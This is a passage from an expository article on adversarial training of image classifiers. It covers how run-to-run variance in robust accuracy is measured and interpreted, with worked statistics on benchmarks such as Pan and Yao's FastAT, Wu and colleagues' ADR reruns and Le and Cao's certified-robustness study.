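# Randomised and Stabilised Adversarial Training, and the Variance of Robustness Across Runs

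## Adversarial training and what differs between two runs

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in pixel values and returns a label. An attacker can often make the network mislabel an image by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is an adversarial example. Adversarial training, the standard defence, attacks the current network at every training step and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a specified attack.

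Training involves many random choices, and a number called the seed fixes most of them. Changing only the seed often shifts robust accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point, and occasionally by tens of points. Some methods deliberately add more randomness, or use statistics of the weights, to improve or stabilise the result. To judge these methods, readers need to know how the training procedure works, where randomness enters it, and what a paper means by "stable".

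### The objective and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of such pairs. The vector $\theta$ holds the network's weights, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The attacker's change to the image is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, usually every $\delta$ that shifts no pixel value by more than a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the common budget is 8/255, which means 8 on the 0-to-255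 scale of pixel values. The inner maximisation finds the permitted change to each image that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation finds the weights that give the lowest average loss ($\mathbb{E}$) under those changes.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a real network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Their CIFAR-10 settings were a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2. For one image, a training step goes like this:

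1. The attack shifts every pixel value by a random amount between −8 and 8.
2. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. Each pixel value moves by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts.
3. Any pixel value now more than 8 away from its original goes back to the limit. This is the projection, and for this kind of budget it amounts to clipping.
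4. After seven rounds of moving and clipping, the procedure computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked image, averages it with the gradients from the rest of the mini-batch (typically 128 images), and takes an ordinary descent step on the weights.

The attack repeats $x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the projection. Suppose a pixel's shift starts at +3 and its gradient stays positive. The shift goes to 5, then 7, then 9, which the projection cuts to 8. A shift that starts at −8 can reach at most +6 in seven steps, so the finished example depends partly on the random start. The attack draws a new start each time the same image comes up.

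The weight update treats the attacked image as fixed data, although the image depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds a true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds here, but defend the update on the empirical grounds that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step case. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced it as $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, a single step of the full budget from the clean image. The reasoning was that networks are close enough to linear for one step to suffice. FGSM needs one gradient where PGD needs seven. However, the loss may curve within the budget, and single-step training can suddenly lose its robustness to PGD, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

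### TRADES and AutoAttack

Training only on attacked images tends to cost accuracy on clean ones. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into natural error, where the network already misclassifies the clean image, and boundary error, where it gets the clean image right but the decision boundary lies within the attacker's reach. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

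$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

The accuracy term $\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)$ compares the network's output on the clean image with the label. The robustness term compares its outputs on the clean image and on an attacked version $x'$ within the budget, without using the label. The weight $1/\lambda$, which many later papers write as $\beta$, sets how much the robustness term counts relative to the accuracy term. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 6 on a large CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy fell from 88.64% to 84.92% and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 49.14% to 56.61%.

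TRADES also needs a random start, but for a different reason. Its attack tries to increase the difference between two outputs that are identical at the clean image, so the gradient there is zero and a sign step would leave the image unchanged. The algorithm therefore adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 before the first step, a far smaller perturbation than PGD's random start.

PGD is also the usual way to score a finished network, and it often overstates robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed its fixed step size and its loss, whose gradient can vanish when the network is very confident. They built AutoAttack from four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a loss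 that does not change when the network's output scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On 49 models without randomness at prediction time, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the drop was more than 10 points for 13 of them. The published TRADES network fell from 56.43% to 53.08%.

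Square Attack is worth including because it uses no gradients and can therefore help detect gradient masking. A network masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but the gradients are of little use for finding them. Gradient attacks then fail, and the network looks robust. If an attack without gradients does much better than PGD, there is a problem with the gradients.

### Where chance enters

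Two runs of one recipe can differ in all of the following:

- the initial weights;
- the order in which training visits the images, and so which images share a mini-batch;
- the augmentation, the random edits that each image gets before the attack. A common recipe pads a 32-by-32 image by 4 pixels, crops it back to size at random and flips it half the time, which makes 162 possible versions of one picture;
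- the start of every attack;
- any noise that the method injects. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*, for instance, draw Gaussian noise for the weights and generate each mini-batch's adversarial examples with one sample of it;
- the hardware. Floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of addition, and a graphics processor may not add in the same order twice. Fixing the seed does not remove this unless the programmer also forces deterministic operations.

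A new seed normally changes everything on that list at once, except the hardware effects, so comparing seeds is not enough to identify which item caused a difference.

The starting point of the attack may have little effect on how hard the resulting adversarial example is. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, although the adversarial examples lay far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions. So the starting point mostly determines which adversarial example the network trains on. This result is for a fixed network, but during training the network changes and generates its own training data. Jin and colleagues point out that a poorly trained network can produce misleading adversarial examples, which then pull the training off course. This feedback loop, which ordinary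 training lacks, could plausibly make small early differences grow, but we can't conclude from the argument alone that it does.

Two more choices, made after training, can change the result as much as the seed does. One is which checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from some point in the run) to keep. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD and saw its robust test error reach 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climb to 51.4% by the end, while the training loss kept falling. They named this robust overfitting, and it means that one run can yield either number, depending on the checkpoint. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compare over twenty training methods that need less computation. They set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and keep the checkpoint with the best accuracy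 on them under 10-step PGD. This keeps test images out of the selection, but with 1,000 images and an accuracy near 55% the sampling error is about 1.6 points (less for the difference between two checkpoints on the same images), so chance also affects which checkpoint is kept. Jin and colleagues use a more generous rule and report the highest robustness that any checkpoint reached.

The other choice is which attack to use for evaluation. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, the fast method LIET has higher accuracy than PGD training with weight averaging under 10-step PGD (56.69% vs. 55.05%), but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (49.99% vs. 50.49%). The ranking of two runs that differ only in seed can also depend on the attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained TRADES with identical settings and different seeds, and a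 run that looked better under PGD was much worse under AutoAttack.

### Means, spreads and the word "stable"

If $n$ runs that differ only in their seed end with robust accuracies $a_1,\dots,a_n$, their mean is $\bar a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i$ and their standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)^2}.$$

Three runs scoring 50, 51 and 52 have a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 1. Using three runs is common. Pan and Yao use seeds 0, 1 and 2, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, also uses three because of limited compute, with only one run on its largest dataset. Three runs give a tolerable estimate of the mean but a very poor estimate of the spread. Even if the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to about six times it. If one run in ten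 collapses, there is a 73% chance that none of the three runs will show it.

A method can raise mean robustness without reducing the variation between runs. Pan and Yao report 44.34 ± 0.17 under AutoAttack for FreeAT, which replays each mini-batch several times to reuse gradients, and 50.10 ± 0.18 for NuAT, which penalises inconsistent outputs around each image. NuAT is almost six points better but, judging from three seeds, about as variable. A method could also prevent an occasional very bad run without changing typical ones, which would shrink the spread a great deal but raise the mean only a little.

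The ± sign does not always refer to variation across seeds. Rice and colleagues report a final error of 51.4 ± 0.41 for the CIFAR-10 network, averaged over the last five epochs (passes through the training data), so the ±0.41 seems to describe variation within one run. Croce and Hein report a ± for networks that use random noise at prediction time, which they get by scoring the same trained network five times.

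"Stable" is also ambiguous. It can mean a small spread across seeds, or smooth progress within one run, with no sudden jumps in loss or accuracy. Jin and colleagues mean something close to the second when they argue that noise will smooth the weight updates. Smooth runs can still have a large spread, since ten of them may settle at ten different accuracies. Li and colleagues use the word in a way that involves both senses, calling a run "unstable" when it ends up with masked gradients and then counting how many seeds produce such a run.

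Algorithmic stability, a term from learning theory, measures how much a trained network's loss can change when one training example is replaced by another. Theorists use it to bound the gap between training and test performance. It is distinct from the spread across seeds. A procedure that ignored its data and returned a random network would be perfectly stable in this sense, yet its results could vary widely between seeds. Stability can also be poor when there is no spread across seeds, since a fully deterministic procedure might be very sensitive to a single training image. For randomised training, the usual definition averages over the random choices before comparing, so it does not measure the spread between seeds. A proof that a method improves algorithmic stability is therefore not, on its own, evidence that its runs will agree.

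### Noise in training and noise at prediction

Methods that inject noise fall into two groups that need different tests. Jin and colleagues add noise to the weights only during training, and their final network has none. Its output for a given image is always the same, so AutoAttack can test it in the usual way.

Other defences keep the noise on at prediction time, so their outputs, and the gradients an attacker sees, vary from one query to the next. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists such stochastic gradients as one way a defence can hide its weaknesses from gradient attacks without removing them. Attackers can counter this by averaging the gradients. When Croce and Hein computed each step of their PGD attacks from 20 gradients at the same point, the robust accuracy of one randomised defence, by Yang and colleagues (2019), dropped from the reported 52.8% to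 26.3%. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample that a popular list of five warning signs of obfuscation fails to catch. A robustness figure for a network with noise at prediction time is weak evidence unless the attack averaged out the noise.

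## How much robust accuracy varies between runs

A robust accuracy comes out of two random procedures, one after the other. Training produces a network, and an attack then scores it. If a researcher repeats both with new seeds, the variances roughly add:

$$s_{\text{total}}^2 \approx s_{\text{training}}^2 + s_{\text{attack}}^2$$

Attacking one finished network several times isolates the second term. For networks without any randomness of their own, it is tiny.

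### The noise of the attack

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) measured how much robust accuracy varies with AutoAttack's random seed. RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. AutoAttack's randomness comes from its starting points and from Square Attack. With four attack seeds per network, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was 0.016 and 0.000 points for two CIFAR-10 networks, 0.018 for a network trained on CIFAR-100 (similar pictures, a hundred classes) and 0.010 for one trained on ImageNet (large photographs, a thousand classes). The CIFAR test sets hold 10,000 images, so each image counts for 0.01 points, and a new attack seed changes the result for one or two of them. For ImageNet the leaderboard uses 5,000 images, and a different result on a single image would account for the whole spread.

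Software versions can affect measured accuracy more than the attack seed does. Croce and colleagues noticed that the clean accuracy of the same ImageNet network varied by up to 0.16 points, or eight images, between versions of the PyTorch libraries. They suspect that the versions resize images slightly differently, and they now use fixed versions.

Variation between runs measures only how repeatable a result is. An attack run with four seeds can give robust accuracies that agree to the second decimal and still miss the same adversarial examples each time, so its result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

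The accuracy of a network that adds random noise at prediction time can change each time it is tested. In *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021) put a layer in front of the network that adds random noise to each image, and average the output over several draws. Over ten tests on unattacked images, the accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.22 points with one draw per image and 0.08 with sixteen. Retesting a randomised network can therefore change its score ten times as much as a new AutoAttack seed changes an ordinary network's score. RobustBench excludes randomised networks, partly because robust accuracy needs a different definition for them.

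### The noise of training

Retraining changes the score more than changing the attack seed does. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) lists every score from five reruns of standard PGD training, using a ResNet-18 tested with a 100-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10. The scores were 52.80, 52.28, 52.74, 52.55 and 52.63, with a mean of 52.60. Their standard deviation is 0.18 with the paper's formula, which divides by $n$ and slightly understates the variation in a small sample, or 0.20 with the $n-1$ formula. If the attack seed contributes a standard deviation of 0.02, it accounts for about 1% of the variance.

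Pan and Yao found a spread of 0.08 points under AutoAttack for PGD training, and 0.15 for PGD training with weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights as the final network. Each figure comes from three seeds, so the true spread behind the 0.08 could be anything from 0.04 to 0.5, which is consistent with the 0.20. A spread of 0.1 to 0.2 points seems a fair working figure for multi-step training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

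Pan and Yao's benchmark is more useful for the cheaper methods, because it measures them all under the same conditions. They built it because public leaderboards mix architectures, training lengths and extra data, so that a high score may come from a bigger network and not from a better algorithm. They rewrote every method in one codebase and fixed the rest:

- a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close relative of it for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet;
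- 100 epochs of stochastic gradient descent in mini-batches of 128, with the same learning-rate schedule and weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero);
- the same crops and flips, and the same softening of the labels;
- no images from outside the training set.

Pan and Yao also write that they apply weight averaging to every method, but their results list PGD training both with and without it, so the plain version is presumably an exception. They test against PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps, AutoAttack, and a supplementary attack called CR Attack.

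Some of their AutoAttack results are given below as the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. FGSM-RS is FGSM from a random start. N-FGSM draws its starting noise from a range wider than the budget, FGSM-PGI starts from gradients saved earlier in training, and ELLE penalises curvature in the loss near each image.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
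| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 |
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 |
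| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 |

Across all 21 methods, the median spread on CIFAR-10 is 0.22 points. Seventeen have spreads below one point, and the other four range from 1.55 to 25.27 points. Most fast methods therefore vary about as much as PGD training does.

Pan and Yao conclude that stability tends to get worse on harder datasets, but their figures support this only weakly. The median spread is 0.22 on CIFAR-10, 0.26 on CIFAR-100 and 0.17 on Tiny-ImageNet. Scores are lower on the harder datasets, however, so the relative spread does rise. NuAT and plain FGSM fit the claim, while ELLE and FGSM-RS become steadier. The table also shows that a method's spread on one dataset is a poor guide to its spread on another.

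### A failed run inside a standard deviation

ELLE's 32.46 ± 25.27 on CIFAR-10 looks like a method that lands anywhere between 7 and 58. It almost certainly isn't. Pan and Yao's paper does not list the three scores, so what follows is a reconstruction from the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose that two runs scored $a$ and the third scored $b$, with $a > b$. Then

$$\bar a = \frac{2a+b}{3}, \qquad s = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

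If two runs had the same robust accuracy $a$ and the third had $b$, a standard deviation of 25.27 gives $a-b = 43.8$. With a mean of 32.46, $a = 47.1$ and $b = 3.3$, so two runs worked and one had almost no robustness.

Other explanations fit the numbers less well. If one run was good and two were bad, the good run would need a score of 61.6, eleven points above the best mean for any method on CIFAR-10. If the standard deviation was calculated by dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$, the failed run would have scored below zero. The two good runs may have had different scores, but if neither scored above 50.5, the failed run must have scored between 3.3 and 3.6.

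The same calculation works for the other attacks, on the assumption that the same run came last each time.

| Attack | Reported by Pan and Yao | Two good runs (reconstructed) | Failed run (reconstructed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.74 ± 3.46 | 52.7 | 46.7 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 48.89 ± 5.98 | 52.3 | 42.0 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 47.19 ± 8.82 | 52.3 | 37.0 |
| CR Attack | 39.77 ± 12.77 | 47.1 | 25.0 |
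| AutoAttack | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 47.1 | 3.3 |

The accuracy of the reconstructed good runs barely changes between 20 and 50 steps of PGD and drops another five points under AutoAttack, much like that of N-FGSM and the other sound networks in the benchmark. The failed run keeps losing accuracy as the attack gets stronger, as one would expect if its gradients point PGD in the wrong direction.

Ten-step PGD shows hardly any of this. ELLE's mean accuracy under this attack is 50.74%, higher than plain PGD training's 48.35%, and even the failed run is less than two points behind. The benchmark also uses ten-step PGD to choose which checkpoint to keep, so it was unlikely to reject the broken network. Li and colleagues found the same discrepancy between PGD and AutoAttack in some TRADES runs.

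Pan and Yao attribute the spread in ELLE's results to catastrophic overfitting and sensitivity to the random start. Their settings may also contribute, since they reimplemented ELLE and trained it on a schedule common to all methods. Three runs are too few to estimate how often ELLE fails, because one failure in three is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

FGSM-RS has the second-largest spread and seems to be a milder case. Its 43.09 ± 5.33 could come from two runs at 46 and one at 37, or from one at 49 and two at 40. No run is near zero, and the spread under ten-step PGD is almost the same (5.09), so the gradients are probably reliable.

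When runs fall into two groups like this, the mean describes neither group, and the standard deviation mostly reflects the gap between the groups. Listing all three scores would take no more space than a mean with a ± value and a footnote.

### Certified robustness over ten seeds

An attack can show that a network fails on an image, but it cannot prove that no adversarial example exists. A verifier tries to prove that no change within a given budget $\epsilon$ alters the network's answer on an image. Certified robustness is the share of test images for which it succeeds. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified score and the accuracy measured under attack. Croce and colleagues note that the certified score is often far below the true value, especially when the network was not trained for certification.

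Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much the certified score depends on the seed. They trained ten small four-layer ResNets on each of two datasets. One was MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. The other came from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and the networks had to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. They used ordinary training, without adversarial examples, and stopped as soon as test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. They then ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

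| Dataset | Budget $\epsilon$ | Mean certified (%) | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

On MNIST, robust accuracy differed by 83 points between the best and worst seeds. Its standard deviation was 28.9 points, which is striking on its own, while that of clean accuracy was 0.057 points. Le and Cao emphasise the ratio between the two standard deviations, which reaches about 500. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because they stopped every run at the same clean accuracy, which kept its spread small by design.

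A certified score probably varies so much more than an attacked one because it is measured at a budget where the score falls steeply. This is an inference, since Le and Cao did not attack their networks. Their average MNIST score drops from 82% at $\epsilon = 0.006$ to 22% at $\epsilon = 0.008$, or about 30 points for every 0.001, so two networks whose safe distances differ by as little as 0.001 can end up 30 points apart. A budget in such a steep range would also magnify small differences between networks under an attack.

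The verifier probably adds some variation that attacked scores don't have. When the verifier runs out of time on an image, the image counts as uncertified even if the network is robust there. How long a proof takes depends on the network's internal structure, for example on how many of its units can switch on or off within the perturbation budget. Networks trained from two seeds could therefore be equally robust but have different certified accuracy because one is harder to verify.

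Ordinary training probably also contributes to the variation between runs. Adversarial training trains every run to resist attacks, but ordinary training has no term for the distance between an image and the decision boundary, so that distance depends on other aspects of the run. Certification therefore may not explain the whole difference between the 28.9 and the 0.2 of PGD training.

Le and Cao's evidence does not establish their main conclusion, that the gains in certified robustness claimed by eleven papers are unconvincing. The papers report gains of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals, and Le and Cao argue that the spread between seeds exceeds these gains. But the papers propose methods meant to improve certified robustness, and nobody has shown that networks produced by such methods vary as much as ordinarily trained ones. The standard deviation between single runs also doesn't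 measure the uncertainty in a difference between averages, which shrinks as more runs are averaged. The advice to report confidence intervals is good, but how much seed variation affects the eleven papers' results is still unknown.

Le and Cao also tested whether the seeds that score well on some images score well on others. They split the 100 images into halves and correlated the ten networks' scores on one half with their scores on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so some networks were much easier to certify than others. On the Mars images it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. With ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% interval of about −0.4 to 0.8, and each score is based on only 50 images, so the weak correlations may mostly reflect the small size of the test. For clean accuracy in ordinary training, Le and Cao cite a 2023 study by Jordan that found a correlation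 of just 0.03, meaning that seeds that did better on one test set did no better on another.

Because robust accuracy varies between runs, it matters whether training ten networks and keeping the best is legitimate. Le and Cao object that this tunes the seed on the test data. Their objection holds when a researcher is comparing two methods, because a good result from one lucky seed doesn't show that the method is better. But someone who needs a single certified network can answer the objection by checking the chosen network on fresh images, and the proof applies to that specific network.

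### What three or five runs can establish

Suppose two methods get three runs each, and both have a spread of 0.4 points. The standard error of the difference between their means is

$$0.4 \times \sqrt{\tfrac13+\tfrac13} = 0.33.$$

With many runs, a difference of 1.96 standard errors would pass the usual two-sided 5% test. With six scores in total the spread is itself uncertain, so the t-test raises the multiplier to 2.78, and $2.78 \times 0.33 = 0.91$. An observed difference of less than about 0.9 points therefore doesn't pass. More runs or a smaller spread bring the threshold down:

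| Runs per method | Threshold at a spread of 0.15 | Threshold at a spread of 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

These thresholds apply to the measured difference. If the true difference is 0.9 points and the spread is 0.4, an experiment with three runs per method will detect it only a little more than half the time. The true difference has to be about 1.2 points for an 80% chance of detection.

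Variation between runs makes some of Pan and Yao's rankings uncertain. They write that the single-step method LIET surpasses PGD training with weight averaging on Tiny-ImageNet, but the gap between 19.88 ± 0.09 and 19.77 ± 0.16 is about one standard error. On CIFAR-10, PGD with weight averaging leads NuAT by 0.39 points, which just passes the test. However, 21 methods make 210 pairs, and about ten would pass by chance if all the methods were equally good. NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI, at 50.10, 49.99 and 49.89, are statistically tied. The gap of more than six points between PGD with and without weight averaging is too large to attribute to chance.

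The t-test assumes that scores cluster around one value, so it is not useful for a method like ELLE, where the main question is how often runs fail.

Showing that a method reduces the spread is much harder than showing that it raises the mean, as the reruns by Wu and colleagues illustrate. Their method, ADR, replaces each image's hard label with a softer one that comes partly from a running average of the network. Five runs with ADR scored 55.13, 54.88, 54.92, 54.91 and 54.73. The worst run with ADR beats the best run without it by almost two points, so the 2.3-point improvement in the mean is secure.

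The standard deviation also fell, from 0.182 to 0.128, and Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of greater stability. The standard test for two spreads is the ratio of the variances:

$$F = \left(\frac{0.182}{0.128}\right)^2 \approx 2.0$$

With five runs in each group, the variance ratio has to reach about 6.4 to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If ADR had no effect on the spread, a ratio of 2 or more in its favour would still occur about one time in four.

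In the same ten runs, the standard deviation of clean accuracy rose from 0.079 without ADR to 0.180 with it, a variance ratio of about 5. The evidence that ADR makes clean accuracy vary more is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes robust accuracy vary less, but both ratios are below the 6.4 threshold. Wu and colleagues mention the rise and call it acceptable. Five runs with ADR and five without seem too few to settle whether it changes the variance of either accuracy.

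How many runs would be enough? The logarithm of a sample variance from $n$ runs has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2/(n-1)}$, so the logarithm of the ratio of two such variances has one of about $2/\sqrt{n-1}$. Halving the spread divides the variance by 4, and $\ln 4 = 1.39$. For an 80% chance of passing the one-sided test, the effect must be about 2.49 standard errors:

$$1.39 = 2.49 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{n-1}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 14$$

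Showing that a spread has halved takes about 14 runs per method, and confirming a reduction as small as ADR's would take about 50. These figures assume normally distributed scores. The variance test is well known to be sensitive to that assumption, and a single collapsed run would invalidate it.

### Settings and checkpoints

Changes to the recipe can easily affect robust accuracy more than the seed does. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang et al., 2020), which compares the basic settings in adversarial training, found that a slightly different weight decay lowered robust accuracy by more than 7 points, about 35 times the seed spread that Wu and colleagues measured. Papers at the time often used different values without comment. So if two papers' results for the same method differ by two or three points, settings are a more likely cause than seeds. Running more seeds won't reveal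 this, because every run of a recipe uses the same settings.

The choice of checkpoint has nearly as large an effect. Wu and colleagues report AutoAttack scores for both the final checkpoint and the "best" one, which had the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on the evaluation set. For PGD training on CIFAR-10, the final checkpoint scores 43.19% and the best scores 48.81%. This 5.6-point difference is robust overfitting, and it also changes ADR's advantage, which is 1.6 points at the best checkpoint and 4.0 at the final one.

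The choice of checkpoint can even reverse a ranking. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has fifty times as many images as the smallest. At their best checkpoints, REAT and AT-BSL, two methods designed for such uneven data, score 32.45% and 32.27% under AutoAttack, ahead of AWP, a general method, at 30.35%. At the last checkpoint they fall to 26.68% and 27.46%, while AWP remains at 30.35%.

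Choosing the best checkpoint is a reasonable way to deal with robust overfitting if the final score is measured on images that were not used for the choice. Using the same images for both makes the reported number too high, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. If ten late checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest will on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 0.3 points, above the true level. PGD with weight averaging leads NuAT by a similar margin.

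The bias does not cancel when both methods follow the same rule, because methods whose scores fluctuate more within a run gain more from it. A method whose scores fluctuate by 0.5 points gains almost 0.8 points. The rule also makes these methods look steadier across runs than they are, since the maximum of ten such scores varies only about 0.6 times as much as a single score.

Choosing the checkpoint on held-out images, as Pan and Yao do, removes the upward bias but can still hide instability. Plain FGSM is known for catastrophic overfitting, yet its robust accuracy in their CIFAR-10 results is 37.28 ± 0.30, which is low but varies little between runs. The selection rule probably picked a checkpoint from before the collapse in all three runs. If so, the ± 0.30 describes the early part of training, and the final weights would do far worse.

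Selecting among seeds biases results in the same way as selecting among checkpoints. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. In the paper by Wu and colleagues, the clean accuracies in the main results match the first of the five reruns for both methods, and in both cases that run happens to be the most robust of the five. This hardly affects the comparison, because each method gains about 0.2 points and the gap between them stays the same. The comparison would be biased if one method reported the best of five runs while its baseline used a single run or a number copied from an older paper. With a standard deviation of 0.4 points, this would add almost half a point to the method's advantage on average.

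## Why adversarial training is unstable in theory, and what added noise changes

Theorists who call adversarial training unstable usually mean that it has poor algorithmic stability, so replacing one training example can change the trained network a lot. They attribute this to the attack inside the training loop, and some recommend adding noise to reduce it. Their argument is about changes to the data, so it may not apply directly to changes of random seed.

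### Uniform stability and the gap between training and test loss

Write $z=(x,y)$ for a labelled image and $h(\theta;z)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ for the robust loss, the loss after the worst permitted change. A training algorithm $A$ turns a dataset $S$ of $n$ examples into weights $A(S)$. In the definition used by Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, $A$ is $\rho$-uniformly stable if every pair of datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example satisfies

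$$\sup_{z}\;\mathbb{E}_A\big[h(A(S);z)-h(A(S');z)\big]\le\rho .$$

The supremum picks the test example on which the two results differ most, and the expectation averages over the algorithm's random choices.

If an algorithm is $\rho$-uniformly stable, its expected test loss exceeds its expected training loss by at most $\rho$. To see why, draw a fresh example $z'$ and swap it for one training example $z_i$, which turns $S$ into $S'$. Both examples come from the same distribution, so on average $A(S)$ has the same loss on $z_i$ as $A(S')$ has on $z'$. Each is a network's loss on an example it trained on. The test loss is the loss of $A(S)$ on $z'$, which it has never seen. So the gap compares $A(S)$ with $A(S')$ on the same example $z'$, and stability limits that difference to $\rho$. (PAC-Bayes bounds reach a similar guarantee through a probability distribution over weights.)

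### Two runs on almost the same data

To bound $\rho$, Hardt and colleagues follow two runs of stochastic gradient descent, one on $S$ and one on $S'$. Both start from the same weights and visit the examples in the same order. Let $d_t$ be the distance between their weights after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ the learning rate. Suppose that the gradient is never longer than $G$, and that the loss is $\beta$-smooth, which means that moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient by at most $\beta$ times that distance. When both runs train on the same example,

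$$d_{t+1}=\big\|(\theta-\theta')-\alpha\big(\nabla h(\theta)-\nabla h(\theta')\big)\big\|\le(1+\alpha\beta)\,d_t .$$

When the two runs reach the replaced example, their gradients may be unrelated, and the distance between the runs can grow by $2\alpha G$. This happens about once in $n$ steps.

If $\alpha\beta=0.01$, a thousand shared steps could multiply a small distance by 21,000. The bound is much better for a convex, or bowl-shaped, loss, because a shared step never increases the distance if $\alpha\le 2/\beta$. Only steps on the replaced example can increase it, so after $T$ steps the expected distance is at most $2\alpha GT/n$, and $\rho\le 2\alpha G^2T/n$. For non-convex losses, Hardt and colleagues need a learning rate that falls like $1/t$. They also use the fact that the runs are identical until they reach the replaced example, which in a random order happens on average halfway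 through the first epoch.

### How the attack creates kinks

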